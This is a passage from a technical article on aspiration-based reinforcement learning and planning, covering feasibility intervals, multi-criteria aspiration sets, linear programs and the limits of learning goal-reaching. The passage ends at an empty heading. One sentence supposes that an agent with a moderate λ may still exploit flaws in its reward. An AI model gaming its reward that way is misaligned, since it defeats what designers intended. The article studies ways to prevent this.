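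Step 2 always succeeds. The lower end of a state's interval is the lower end of some action's interval, so that action's aspiration cannot exceed the current one. By the same argument at the upper end, some action's aspiration is at least the current one.

Take a robot shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works. It can take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. It can also stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. Suppose that it should bring back 2.5 apples on average:

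| Action | Feasibility interval | Aspiration for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks walking and staying at home as its two candidates, it walks with probability 5/6. At the market it buys 3 apples, the fewest possible, so the mean over both candidates is 2.5. If public transport is one of the candidates, the robot takes it with certainty, because 2.5 lies inside that action's interval.

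In that case 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot arrives in time, its aspiration becomes 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, so it buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. If it arrives late, its aspiration becomes 0. The mean is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. The robot buys more when it arrives in time to make up for the trips on which it arrives late. A hard update would leave the aspiration at 2.5 on arrival, since the robot has not received any apples yet. The robot would then buy the minimum of 3 and average only 2.

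Sometimes several actions have intervals that contain the aspiration. For example, both walking and public transport can meet a target of 3.5, so the robot may choose either or toss a coin. If the chosen action's interval does not contain the aspiration, the agent has to aim for one end of that interval, and from then on it behaves exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser.

Step 1 moves the aspiration only as far as necessary. The algorithm could instead rescale it from the state's interval to the action's, which would lead to fewer extreme aspirations but more random results. For example, suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and should end up with one. On the first day, buying nothing leaves a possible total of 0 to 1, and buying an apple leaves 1 to 2. The target of 1 lies in both intervals, so step 1 gives both actions an aspiration of 1. On the second day, the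 agent does the opposite of what it did on the first, so it always gets exactly one apple.

With rescaling in step 1, the target lies halfway up the state's interval, so the aspirations become 0.5 and 1.5. The agent tosses a coin, aims for 0.5 on the second day and tosses a coin again. It ends up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples a quarter of the time, but the mean is still 1.

The algorithm leaves the choice of the two candidates open, so a designer can base it on safety criteria. The rule for setting aspirations treats each action separately because searching through all pairs or larger sets of actions would take much longer. Dima and colleagues find that preparing an episode takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions. The work at each later step grows with the number of actions but not with the number of states.

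These guarantees hold only if the agent's model is correct. If day one of the two-day job really paid 0 or 4, an agent with the original model would still aim for 4 on day two and average 6 in total. Rescaling would not correct the error, because the new aspiration does not depend on what the agent has received.

### Learning a fixed relative aspiration

Dumas began with the harder case, in which the agent has no model and must learn from experience. He modified Q-learning and its neural-network version, DQN. His project page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes the work as an internship in the final year of a bachelor's degree.

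His first method fixes a number λ between 0 and 1, which he calls the local relative aspiration. In every state, the agent aims for an expected value of

min Q(s, a) + λ × (max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)),

where the minimum and maximum run over the available actions. If some action has exactly this value, the agent takes it. Otherwise it mixes the closest action above with the closest action below. With λ = 1 it maximises, and with λ = 0 it minimises.

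Learning only requires replacing the maximum of Q in the next state, in the Q-learning update, with the value a fraction λ of the way from the minimum to the maximum. Dumas reports that another intern proved that the estimates converge for every λ.

In the two-day job, the agent's expected return is 3 + 5λ, so λ = 0.8 gives 7. The expected return is linear in λ whenever actions affect only the rewards and not the next state, but it can be nonlinear otherwise. Suppose that an agent must first choose between stopping with nothing and going on to a second choice, where it can take 20 or 0. It averages 20λ at the second choice, so going on is worth 20λ and stopping is worth 0. The agent therefore goes on with probability λ, and its expected return is λ × 20λ = 20λ². With λ = 0.5 it averages 5, which is a quarter of the maximum rather than half. With ten such choices in a row, λ = 0.9 would give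 it only about 35% of the maximum.

A designer who wants a particular expected return therefore cannot choose the right λ without knowing the environment. An agent with λ below 1 will not maximise, but it may come close enough to exploit flaws in the reward. A fixed λ can also add needless randomness. In one of Dumas's examples, an agent could get a return of exactly 2 by taking the better action first and the worse action second. With the same λ for both steps, it can average 2 only by tossing a coin at each step.

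### Learning to rescale

To specify the expected return directly, Dumas needed to pass an aspiration from step to step, as the planning algorithm does. He states two conditions that, if met at every step, make the expected return equal the original target. The aspiration must be consistent, meaning it equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected next aspiration. It must also be feasible, meaning it lies between the lowest and highest Q-values in the current state. Hard updates keep the aspiration consistent but can make it infeasible.

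Rescaling satisfies both conditions, but a learner without a model cannot calculate the ends of the interval for an action, because they depend on the probabilities of the next states. Dumas's algorithm therefore learns three functions at once. Let v_min and v_max be the lowest and highest values of Q in the next state. After each step, the agent moves

- Q_low(s, a) towards r + γ × v_min,
- Q_high(s, a) towards r + γ × v_max, and
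- Q(s, a) towards r + γ × (v_min + λ × (v_max − v_min)).

Here λ is the position of Q(s, a) between Q_low(s, a) and Q_high(s, a), and it also sets the aspiration for the next state. A smoothing parameter, μ, keeps successive values of λ close together so that the agent does not swing between maximising and minimising. Q_high is the expected return if the agent maximises for one step and then goes back to its usual policy, whereas the planner's Q_max is the expected return if the agent maximises until the end.

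Near the end of the internship, Dumas noticed that his proof of consistency does not depend on this choice of Q_low and Q_high. The agent can instead rescale between the values of other suitable reference policies, which he calls safety bounds. A designer can train one agent with a low λ and another with a high λ, then use their values as the ends of the interval.

In the two-day job, the reference agents with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.9 average 4 and 7.5 overall, and 1 and 4.5 on day two. A target of 7 is six-sevenths of the way from 4 to 7.5. Six-sevenths of the way from 1 to 4.5 is 4, so the agent again aims for 4 on day two. With an overall target of 8, the agent would aim for 7.5.

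This version has practical advantages over learning three functions that depend on each other. A designer can train the two reference agents separately, with any suitable algorithm, and can change the target later without retraining. The planning post also suggests replacing the maximiser and minimiser with two more moderate policies, to make extreme actions less likely.

### Results on three small tasks

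Dumas tested neural-network versions of these algorithms on three tasks, with rewards scaled so that the best policy has a return of 1. The first task is a bandit with noisy rewards and a fixed number of rounds. The second is a boat race, in which the agent moves around a small grid, gaining 3 whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction and losing 1 for any other move. The third is an empty grid, in which the agent has to reach the opposite corner of a room. It receives a reward only when it arrives, and the reward is smaller if it takes longer. Each result is an average over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

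Across fixed values of λ, the mean return rose linearly in the bandit, as the theory predicts. In the boat race, the curve looked quadratic. The curve for the empty grid also looked roughly quadratic, but it was noisy and dropped at λ = 1, where the agent is an ordinary DQN. DQN was unstable on this task, and Dumas did not have time to tune it.

Rescaling did worse than hard updates in these tests, even though the proof covers only rescaling. The estimates of Q were too low early in training, so the algorithm misjudged what was feasible and adopted poor strategies. By the time the estimates could have improved, the agent had mostly stopped exploring, so it kept those strategies.

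Dumas tried a correction for the bandit. When the current aspiration exceeds the estimated value of the chosen action, the agent adds the difference to its next aspiration. The correction averages zero once the estimates are right. Early in training, the estimates were too low, so the agent always seemed to be behind, picked the best arms and overshot the target. Later in training, it learned to avoid reward towards the end of each episode, and its mean return eventually fell to about the target.

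He then mixed the two methods using a parameter ρ, which is 0 for pure hard updates and 1 for rescaling with the correction. To score each setting, he trained the agent on ten targets. His error measure sums the squared gaps between the mean return and each target and includes a square root, so a perfect agent scores 0. A small ρ, close to hard updates, was crucial for a low error. The effect of the smoothing parameter μ was harder to predict.

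The version with two reference agents helps to explain why. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and the boat race, both reference agents had settled on their final policies, but their estimated values were still too low. Training for a million steps improved the estimates, and pure rescaling then performed as well as hard updates, whose performance had not changed.

A maximiser only needs to rank actions correctly. If every estimate in the two-day job were half its true value, a maximiser would still gamble on day two and average 8. Suppose an agent with the same halved estimates aims for 3.5 by rescaling. Its estimates give a feasibility interval from 1.5 to 4, so its target is 80% of the way up. On day two, the estimated interval runs from 0 to 2.5, so the rescaled target is 2, which is the agent's estimate for steady work. It therefore works steadily, and its true average is 7,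 twice its target.

Hard updates are less sensitive to such errors because the agent subtracts the rewards it has received. With the same halved estimates, it would rest after earning 6 and gamble after earning 0, for an average of 5.5, which is still too high but closer to 3.5. In a task with many rounds, an agent that overshoots early can often recover by collecting nothing for the rest of the episode, and the bandit agents did something similar.

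On the empty grid, the version with two reference agents did poorly. Dumas suggests, but did not test, that the low-λ agent mostly learned to linger in the starting corner while the high-λ agent learned to head for the exit. Each would then have good estimates only for the part of the room it visited. He proposes training both on the states that the combined agent visits.

Dumas was new to reinforcement learning, and these were preliminary experiments on tasks that ordinary methods mostly handle easily. He concludes that the algorithms are promising for bandits but not stable enough to replace maximising ones.

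Heitzig then switched to planning with a known model, because the difficulties came more from the learning algorithms than from the aspirations he wanted to study. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues, released in 2024 and corrected in February 2025, extends the planning approach to several quantities at once. They remark that adapting it to learning would be straightforward. The proof would carry over, but a learner would again need accurate values for its reference policies, which Dumas's agents often lacked. Decision Transformers are trained on recorded episodes to produce a requested return, which is the same kind of target, but they do not compute a feasibility interval.

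## Acceptable ranges and several criteria at once

Few tasks need the expected return to equal one exact number, so Dima and colleagues let the designer specify an aspiration set, a convex set of acceptable expected totals. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. For a single criterion such as pay, the aspiration set is an interval, for example "between 6 and 8 on average". For several criteria, it is a region with one dimension per criterion.

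One of their examples is an order for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, costing at most €1 apiece. The set contains every combination of oranges, apples and cost that fits this description. The designer doesn't have to say how many euros an orange is worth, because the set already defines which trade-offs are acceptable.

### Probabilities as expected totals

A criterion can also be the probability of an event, since this is the expected total when the agent receives 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose a delivery robot should arrive on time with probability at least 0.9 and damage the parcel with probability at most 0.05. The aspiration set is then a rectangle, with the first coordinate between 0.9 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.05. In general, lower or upper bounds on the probabilities of several events define a box with one dimension per event. The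 events need not be independent or mutually exclusive.

The box limits each probability separately, so it guarantees only a probability of at least 0.85 that the robot arrives on time with the parcel undamaged. A designer who needs a higher probability can add "on time and undamaged" as a third event.

The final state must also show whether the event happened. In the two-day job it does not show whether the return reached 7, so the designer has to add the pay collected so far to the state, which can greatly enlarge the state space in a longer problem. Events along the way also have to be recorded, and tracking which of q places the agent has visited can take 2^q versions of each state. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) shows that this growth is hard to avoid. Deciding whether a policy can reach several sets of states, each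 with a given probability, takes polynomial time for a fixed number of sets but is PSPACE-hard when the number is not fixed.

### The achievable region

Take the two-day job with two criteria, the mean return and the probability that the return is at least 7. With day one's pay in the state, the job has nine deterministic memoryless policies. Six of them form the corners of a hexagon:

| After earning 0 | After earning 6 | Mean return | Probability of at least 7 |
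|---|---|---|---|
| rest | rest | 3 | 0 |
| work steadily | rest | 5 | 0 |
| work steadily | gamble | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| gamble | gamble | 8 | 0.5 |
| gamble | work steadily | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| rest | work steadily | 5 | 0.5 |

The other three lie inside it. An agent can reach any point in the hexagon by choosing one of the corner policies at random before the episode and following it throughout.

No policy lies outside the hexagon. If one did, a straight line would separate it from the hexagon, and it would score higher than all nine deterministic policies on a measure of distance across that line. But such a score is a weighted sum of the two criteria, so it is an ordinary expected return, and some deterministic memoryless policy always maximises it. For example, with a weight of 1 on pay and 10 on reaching 7, gambling after a 0 is worth 5 + 5 = 10, against 4 for steady work. After a 6, steady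 work is worth 4 + 10 = 14, against 10 for gambling. The best policy for these weights is therefore to gamble after a 0 and work steadily after a 6, which gives the corner at (7.5, 0.75).

The same argument applies to any finite, acyclic process and any number of criteria. The achievable region is a convex polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions, and deterministic memoryless policies achieve its corners.

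At a mean of exactly 7, the probability of reaching 7 can be anything from 0.2 to 0.7. The agent gets 0.7 if it works steadily after earning 6 on day one, and after earning 0 gambles with probability 0.8 and otherwise rests. It gets 0.2 if it swaps these two responses. An agent that ignores day one's pay can only get between 0.4 and 0.5.

Steady work on every second day gives the point (7, 0.5), which is inside the hexagon. No weighting of the two criteria makes it optimal, so a designer who wants this result cannot get it by adjusting weights and maximising.

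*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) extends some of these results to processes that never end. If every policy has finite expected totals on d criteria, an agent can match any policy's expected totals by randomising among at most d + 1 deterministic policies, although these may need memory and the set of achievable totals need not be a polytope. In one example, a commuter during a rail strike wants to arrive within 40 time units with probability above 0.9 and to take less than 27 on average. No deterministic plan achieves both, but the commuter can do so by choosing at random, before setting out, between always waiting for the train and switching to a bicycle after two failed attempts.

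Computing the whole region can be impractical even with two criteria. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives examples with two goal states in which the number of the region's corners grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states. A practical planner therefore has to meet the aspiration without listing all the corners.

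### Shifting and shrinking an interval

The algorithm of Dima and colleagues is easiest to follow with one criterion. Recall the robot that shops for apples, and suppose the household accepts any average from 2 to 5. For each action, the robot slides a copy of this interval into the action's feasibility interval, and shrinks the copy if it is too long to fit:

| Action | Feasibility interval | Aspiration interval for the action |
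|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Public transport | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The robot then picks one action freely. It can take public transport with certainty, because 2 to 4 lies within the acceptable range. If it picks staying at home, it must mix in an action that offsets it, such as walking. Staying at home with probability 1/3 and walking with probability 2/3 gives an average between 2 and 4, and any higher probability of staying at home could bring the average below 2. With an exact target of 3.5 and the same two candidates, the robot would walk every time.

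Suppose the robot takes public transport. The midpoint of its interval, 3, is halfway between the lowest and highest feasible values. If it arrives in time, the feasible values run from 3 to 6, so it moves the midpoint to 4.5 and keeps the interval's length, accepting 3.5 to 5.5. If it arrives late, only 0 is feasible and the interval shrinks to that point. Since the robot arrives in time with probability 2/3, the overall average lies between about 2.3 and 3.7, within the original 2 to 4. Shrinking the interval never breaks the guarantee, because it only removes acceptable values, but it leaves the agent less freedom later.

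This procedure can turn a satisficer into an agent that avoids the maximum. Suppose public transport is the only option and the household wants at least 3 apples on average. The acceptable interval is then 3 to 4, which includes the maximum. If the robot arrives in time, the interval becomes 4.75 to 5.75, and buying the maximum of 6 every time is no longer acceptable.

### From intervals to triangles

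With d criteria, the algorithm replaces each feasible region with a simplex, a shape with d + 1 corners (a triangle for two criteria). The planner picks d + 1 reference policies and uses backward induction to compute their expected totals from every state and after every action. These totals are the corners of the simplices. Each simplex lies within the true feasible region, so the agent only aims for achievable totals, though it may miss some of them.

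In the two-day job, the reference policies could be the ones at the corners (3, 0), (7.5, 0.25) and (7.5, 0.75). At a mean of 7, the triangle they form covers probabilities from about 0.22 to 0.67, slightly less than the full range.

Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, with only one possible set of weights. The point (6.6, 0.5), for example, has weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The agent keeps the same weights when it moves to the next state, just as it kept its relative position in an interval when it had one criterion. The reference policies give these expected totals for day two:

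| Day-two state | Rest | Work steadily | Gamble | New aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After earning 0 | (0, 0), weight 0.2 | (4, 0), weight 0.2 | (5, 0.5), weight 0.6 | (3.8, 0.3) |
| After earning 6 | (0, 0), weight 0.2 | (4, 1), weight 0.6 | (5, 0.5), weight 0.2 | (3.4, 0.7) |

The two new aspirations average (3.6, 0.5), and the average pay of 3 from day one brings the total back to (6.6, 0.5).

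Now suppose that any mean from 6.3 to 6.9 is acceptable, with any probability from 0.45 to 0.55. These ranges form a rectangle centred on the same point as before, (6.6, 0.5). After a 0, the agent centres a copy of the rectangle on (3.8, 0.3), where it just fits into the triangle. With the exact target, the agent would have to work steadily with probability 0.2. With the rectangle, it can raise this to 0.4, gambling with probability 0.5 and resting with probability 0.1.

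When a state offers many actions, the agent chooses between them as follows:

1. For each corner of the state's simplex, draw a line from the centre of the aspiration set to that corner, and pick an action whose own simplex touches the line. The reference policy for that corner always supplies one.
2. Pick one more action freely from all those available.
3. For each candidate, slide a copy of the aspiration set into the action's simplex, shrinking it if necessary. The copies for the actions from step 1 move towards their corners, and the copy for the free choice moves towards the centre of its simplex.
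4. Find probabilities for the candidates such that the average of their sets lies within the original set, and make the free choice as likely as possible.

Step 4 always has a solution because the actions from step 1 pull the aspiration in directions that surround its centre, so the agent can make the pulls cancel out. A designer can use the free choice to apply other preferences, such as low variance or similarity to a familiar default policy. The agent can also shrink its sets more than necessary, which makes the free choice more likely now but leaves the agent less freedom later.

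### What is proved about the cost

Once the planner has suitable reference policies, preparing an episode takes one backward pass per policy. Dima and colleagues also prove bounds on the computation time at each step. If the aspiration set is itself a simplex, choosing an action takes time proportional to the number of actions and to d⁴, and updating the set afterwards takes time proportional to d³. Both times also depend on the numerical precision.

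The bounds for other shapes increase with the number of corners. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so a long list of separate limits on event probabilities could require a lot of computation. The designer could avoid this by aiming for a simplex inside the box.

The method for finding the reference policies has no proven bound on its running time. It first picks a feasible point in the aspiration set, then searches for policies whose expected totals surround that point. Each attempt uses backward induction to find a policy whose expected totals lie roughly in a chosen direction from the point, and the next attempt searches on the opposite side from the policies found so far. The search stops when the point lies within a simplex whose corners are the expected totals of d + 1 of these policies.

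They tested the search on random processes with ten steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of criteria d from 1 to 8. The average number of attempts was always below 2d + 1, the number expected if each attempt landed in a random direction from the point. They conjecture that the average also grows in proportion to d in other well-behaved random environments.

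The tests provide little evidence about structured tasks, where the achievable region may be long and thin. The search uses angles, so a change of units can affect it. In the two-day job, the hexagon is 5 units wide but 0.75 high, so from a point near its middle, most of the region lies almost directly to the left or right. Measuring the pay in a currency worth ten times as much would reduce the hexagon's width to 0.5 and leave its height unchanged.

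### A linear program over state-action frequencies

An older method, from research on constrained Markov decision processes, avoids the search for reference policies. In these processes, an agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains that ordinary backward induction fails here because the best policy may have to randomise. The solution is to choose how often the agent takes each action in each state, then derive the policy from those frequencies.

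Let n(s, a) be the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. These frequencies cannot be negative, and the agent must leave each non-terminal state as often as it enters it:

Σ n(s, a) over a = start(s) + Σ p(s | s′, a′) n(s′, a′) over s′ and a′,

where start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 otherwise. Any frequencies that satisfy these conditions belong to some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability n(s, a) / Σ n(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b in s. If r_j(s, a) is the average amount that action a adds to criterion j, the expected total for that criterion is Σ n(s, a) r_j(s, a). This is linear in the frequencies, so if the aspiration set has flat sides, the whole problem is a linear program.

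In the two-day job, the frequencies for the three actions after a 0 sum to 1/2, as do those after a 6. Let w₀ and g₀ be the frequencies of steady work and gambling after a 0, and w₆ and g₆ those after a 6. Then

mean return = 3 + 4(w₀ + w₆) + 5(g₀ + g₆), and
probability of at least 7 = g₀/2 + w₆ + g₆/2.

Fixing the mean at 7 and maximising the probability of reaching 7 gives w₆ = 0.5 and g₀ = 0.4, with a frequency of 0.1 for resting after a 0. Dividing g₀ by 1/2, the probability of a 0, gives a probability of 0.8 for gambling after a 0. This is the policy described earlier, which reaches 7 with probability 0.7.

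Etessami and colleagues use such a program to decide in polynomial time whether a policy can meet several lower limits on the probabilities of reaching different goal states. They also handle processes with cycles, after first ensuring that the expected numbers of visits are finite. In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) prove that, under mild conditions, a problem with J constraints on non-negative costs has an optimal solution that mixes at most J + 1 deterministic memoryless policies, even with infinitely many states.

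For a known process of moderate size, the linear program is the safer choice because it gives an exact answer and has a proven polynomial bound. However, it fixes the policy for all states in advance, whereas the simplex algorithm chooses each action only when the agent reaches the state. The linear program must also handle every state and action at once, while the simplex algorithm needs only backward passes and some small linear programs along the way.

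### Learning to approach the set

When the process is unknown, an agent can learn to move its expected totals towards the aspiration set. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, do this with an algorithm called ApproPO, which builds on David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability in repeated games. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Choose a weight for each criterion, to penalise movement away from the target set.
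2. Train a policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, using the weighted sum of the criteria as the reward.
3. Estimate the policy's expected totals and adjust the weights accordingly.

Suppose pay for the two-day job should average at most 7 and reach 7 with probability at least 0.6. If the first pass produces an agent that always gambles, its average pay of 8 is too high and its 0.5 probability of reaching 7 is too low. The weights then shift to penalise pay and reward reaching 7. After T passes, the algorithm returns a policy that picks one of the T trained policies at random for each episode.

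If the target set is achievable, the distance between the final policy's expected totals and the set is at most about

c/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁,

where c depends on the size of the totals, ε₀ is how far each trained policy may fall short of the best one for its reward, and ε₁ is the error in estimating its totals. To bring the first term down to ε, the algorithm needs about 1/ε² passes, or around 10,000 for an error of 0.01 when c is 1. The other two terms do not shrink with more passes. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (2023) improves the dependence on the number of constraints by measuring distance by the largest single violation.

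ApproPO can be much faster in practice. When the aim is only to reach the set, each pass needs only a policy whose reward is above a threshold, so training can stop before finding the best one. The algorithm also stores earlier policies and reuses one if it already does well enough under the new weights. Miryoosefi and colleagues tested it on a small grid in which a Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The rover had to keep its discounted probability of hitting a rock below 0.2 and its average reward above −0.17. ApproPO met both requirements after about 8,000 steps in the environment, roughly as many as a method designed for simple limits of this kind needed. It could also make the rover spread its visits more evenly over part of the grid, a convex requirement that the other method cannot handle.

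Dima and colleagues suggest that a learning version of their algorithm might need far fewer passes than ApproPO, since the number would grow with d rather than 1/ε². This comparison is between a conjectured average and a worst-case bound. Their version would also need accurate values for its reference policies, as Dumas's agents did, whereas ApproPO needs only each policy's average totals over whole episodes, which it can measure directly.

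## Maximising the probability of reaching a goal state

A designer who cares about a single event may want to make it as likely as possible, rather than accept any probability within a range. The event is often the agent reaching a goal, such as delivering a parcel. A policy's reachability probability is the probability that an episode ever enters a given set of goal states. An episode either succeeds or fails, so the agent gains nothing from doing more than reaching the goal, but it still maximises its probability of success.

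Like any event probability, the probability of reaching a goal state can be written as an expected return. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it first enters a goal state, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. Earning at least 7 also counts as reaching a goal state if the state includes the total earned so far.

Discounting would change the objective. With γ = 0.99, a route that is certain to reach the goal at step 100 would have a value of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so an agent would prefer a gamble that reaches the goal at step 1 with probability 0.4.

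### The equations and the linear program

As with other expected returns, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal. Without a time limit, the best way to continue from a state does not even depend on how long the agent has taken to get there. The highest success probabilities satisfy

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

with V = 1 in goal states and V = 0 in dead ends, which are states from which no policy can reach the goal.

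Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, describe the standard way to compute these values. A planner first finds the dead ends by searching the graph of possible transitions. It then solves a linear program for the smallest values that satisfy

V(s) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every other state s and every action a.

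The program minimises the values, although the agent maximises, because the inequalities require each value to be at least that of the best action. Like the linear program for discounted costs, it can be solved in polynomial time if the input lists every state.

### Loops and false solutions

The linear program asks for the smallest values because the equations alone can have many solutions. Suppose that an agent can either stay where it is or try once for the goal. Trying succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The equation for this state is

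V = max(V, 0.6),

where the first term comes from staying. Every value from 0.6 to 1 satisfies it, but the agent cannot succeed with probability above 0.6. A value of 0.9 would mean that staying is worth 0.9 because staying again later is worth 0.9, although the agent never reaches the goal that way.

Knowing the correct values is not enough to choose an action. With V = 0.6, staying and trying both attain the maximum, but an agent that always stays never succeeds. The planner has to break such ties so that the agent eventually leaves the loop.

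Value iteration, which starts from a guess for V and applies the equation repeatedly, can therefore give the wrong values. In this example, a guess of 1 never changes, while a guess of 0 becomes 0.6 after one update. Starting from 0 everywhere except at the goal always leads to the right values, because after n updates V(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps.

Knowing when to stop value iteration is hard, however. Suppose a state has only one action, which leads to the goal with probability 0.0001, to a dead end with probability 0.0001, and otherwise back to the same state. The true value is 0.5. But the first update raises V only from 0 to 0.0001, so a program that stops when values change by less than 0.001 would return 0.0001.

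Bounded value iteration computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal, and stops when the two are close. The upper bound starts at 1, and loops can keep it from converging to the true value. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) gives an example in which two non-goal states lead only to each other. Their upper bounds stay at 1, so the start state's bounds converge to 0.5 and 1, although its true value is 0.5.

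To fix this, the planner finds the end components, which are sets of states and actions within which an agent can move around for ever. It merges each one into a single state and, unless the component contains a goal, gives the actions that stay inside it a value of 0. In the first example, this leaves only the attempt, so V = 0.6. In the second, no action leaves the merged state, so its value is 0 and both bounds for the start state become 0.5.

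### Problems too large to list

Planning problems are often described by a list of true-or-false facts and the actions that change them. Maximising the probability of reaching a goal state is EXP-complete in this form, so any algorithm needs exponential time in some cases.

A solver may still need to examine only a small part of the state space if it uses heuristic search, which starts with optimistic values and explores only the states that the currently best-looking policy can reach. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) compared many exact solvers of this kind with value iteration on 1,089 problems. Value iteration failed only when it ran out of time or memory while building the state space. Heuristic search raised the share of problems solved by 9% even when it started with a value of 1 everywhere, and by 12% when it also recognised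 some dead ends in advance. At the time, no one had a better way to compute an upper bound on the success probability.

Optimistic starting values bring back the problem with loops. An earlier method, FRET, runs a complete search, merges the loops it finds among all the actions that currently look best, and repeats. At first almost every action looks best, so FRET can end up examining nearly the whole state space. Steinmetz and colleagues looked for loops only among the actions in the current policy, which raised coverage by 32% on problems with loops.

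They also tested a satisficing version of the task, in which the solver only has to decide whether some policy succeeds with at least a given probability. For example, someone assessing a computer network might ask whether an attacker could reach the customer database with probability above 0.01. The solver can stop as soon as its lower bound reaches the threshold or its upper bound falls below it. Stopping early raised coverage by 8% for a threshold of 0.2 and by 7% for 0.9.

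### Success against cost

Planners often minimise the expected cost of reaching a goal. This works if some policy is certain to reach the goal and wandering forever incurs a high cost, but it can fail when the agent cannot be sure of avoiding dead ends. If costs keep accumulating in a dead end, every policy may have an infinite expected cost. If dead ends incur no further cost, a policy that gets stuck in one can have a lower expected cost than a policy that reaches the goal.

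*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example with three main options. Two of them reach the goal with probability 0.95 and have mean costs of 1.1 and 2.1. The third has a mean cost of −0.9 because its first step has a cost of −1, so minimising the mean cost selects it even though it reaches the goal with probability only 0.05.

He proposes to keep only the policies with the highest success probability, then choose the one with the lowest cost averaged over successful episodes. In the example, this selects the first option, whose average cost is about 1.05. Both quantities are finite for any memoryless policy, even if dead ends incur costs for ever. When all costs are positive, his method finds the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

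This rule gives reliability absolute priority over cost. It ranks a route that costs 1,000 and succeeds with probability 0.951 above one that costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.950. With a fixed penalty for failure instead, the more expensive route would rank higher only if the penalty exceeded 999,000. The rule also ignores the cost of failed episodes, so a policy that incurs large costs before failing can rank equal to one that fails at no cost.

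Another option is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal within a cost budget. The remaining budget then becomes part of the state. If every action has a positive cost, the agent can never return to an earlier state, so one backward pass is enough to solve the problem. The budget limits the cost of every successful episode, unlike a constraint on expected total cost, which limits only the average.

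Discounted costs create a different problem. Savas and colleagues consider an agent that can wait for free or pay 1 to move to the goal, and must reach the goal with the highest possible probability, which is 1. If it moves with probability δ at each step, its expected discounted cost is

δ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

With γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is about 0.53 for δ = 0.1, 0.09 for δ = 0.01 and 0.01 for δ = 0.001. The agent can always reduce the cost by delaying longer, but if δ = 0 it never arrives, so no policy is optimal. A planner can efficiently find a memoryless policy whose cost is as close as desired to the unattainable minimum, but such a policy may need to randomise. It is NP-complete to decide whether a deterministic memoryless policy can have the highest success probability and keep the discounted cost below a given limit.

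### Learning to reach a goal

All these methods assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities. A learner that has to estimate them would ideally have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. This means that, for any error ε and failure probability δ, the learner's policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of samples needed depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Such guarantees exist for discounted rewards, but not for reachability without a time limit.

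Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove this with two processes that differ only in which of two actions leads to the goal. In both, the agent starts in a state where each action leaves it in place with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one action takes it to the goal and the other to a dead end. An agent that always chooses the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, while one that always chooses the wrong action never reaches it.

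Until the learner sees an escape from the starting state, it cannot tell the two processes apart, and any rule it uses to choose a policy must fail at least half the time in one of them. The probability of seeing no escape in N attempts is (1 − p)^N. The learner's chance of failure in that process is therefore at least half of this, so it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every process. Letting the learner sample any action in any state would not help.

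A time limit removes the difficulty. If the right action has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the goal at each step, an agent with only 100 steps succeeds with probability at most 0.0001, so choosing the wrong action hardly matters. Discounting has the same effect, because it makes distant success almost worthless. Yang and colleagues prove a more general result for linear temporal logic, a language for describing tasks such as "always avoid obstacles and eventually reach the exit". A task in this language has an efficient PAC guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the agent has succeeded.

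In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety tasks, in which the agent must avoid bad states forever, and note that their proof adapts to reachability. They connect this result to the effect of small model errors. Even if two models differ by an arbitrarily small amount, the best policy for one can succeed with probability 0 in the other, where a different policy succeeds with probability 1.

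### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

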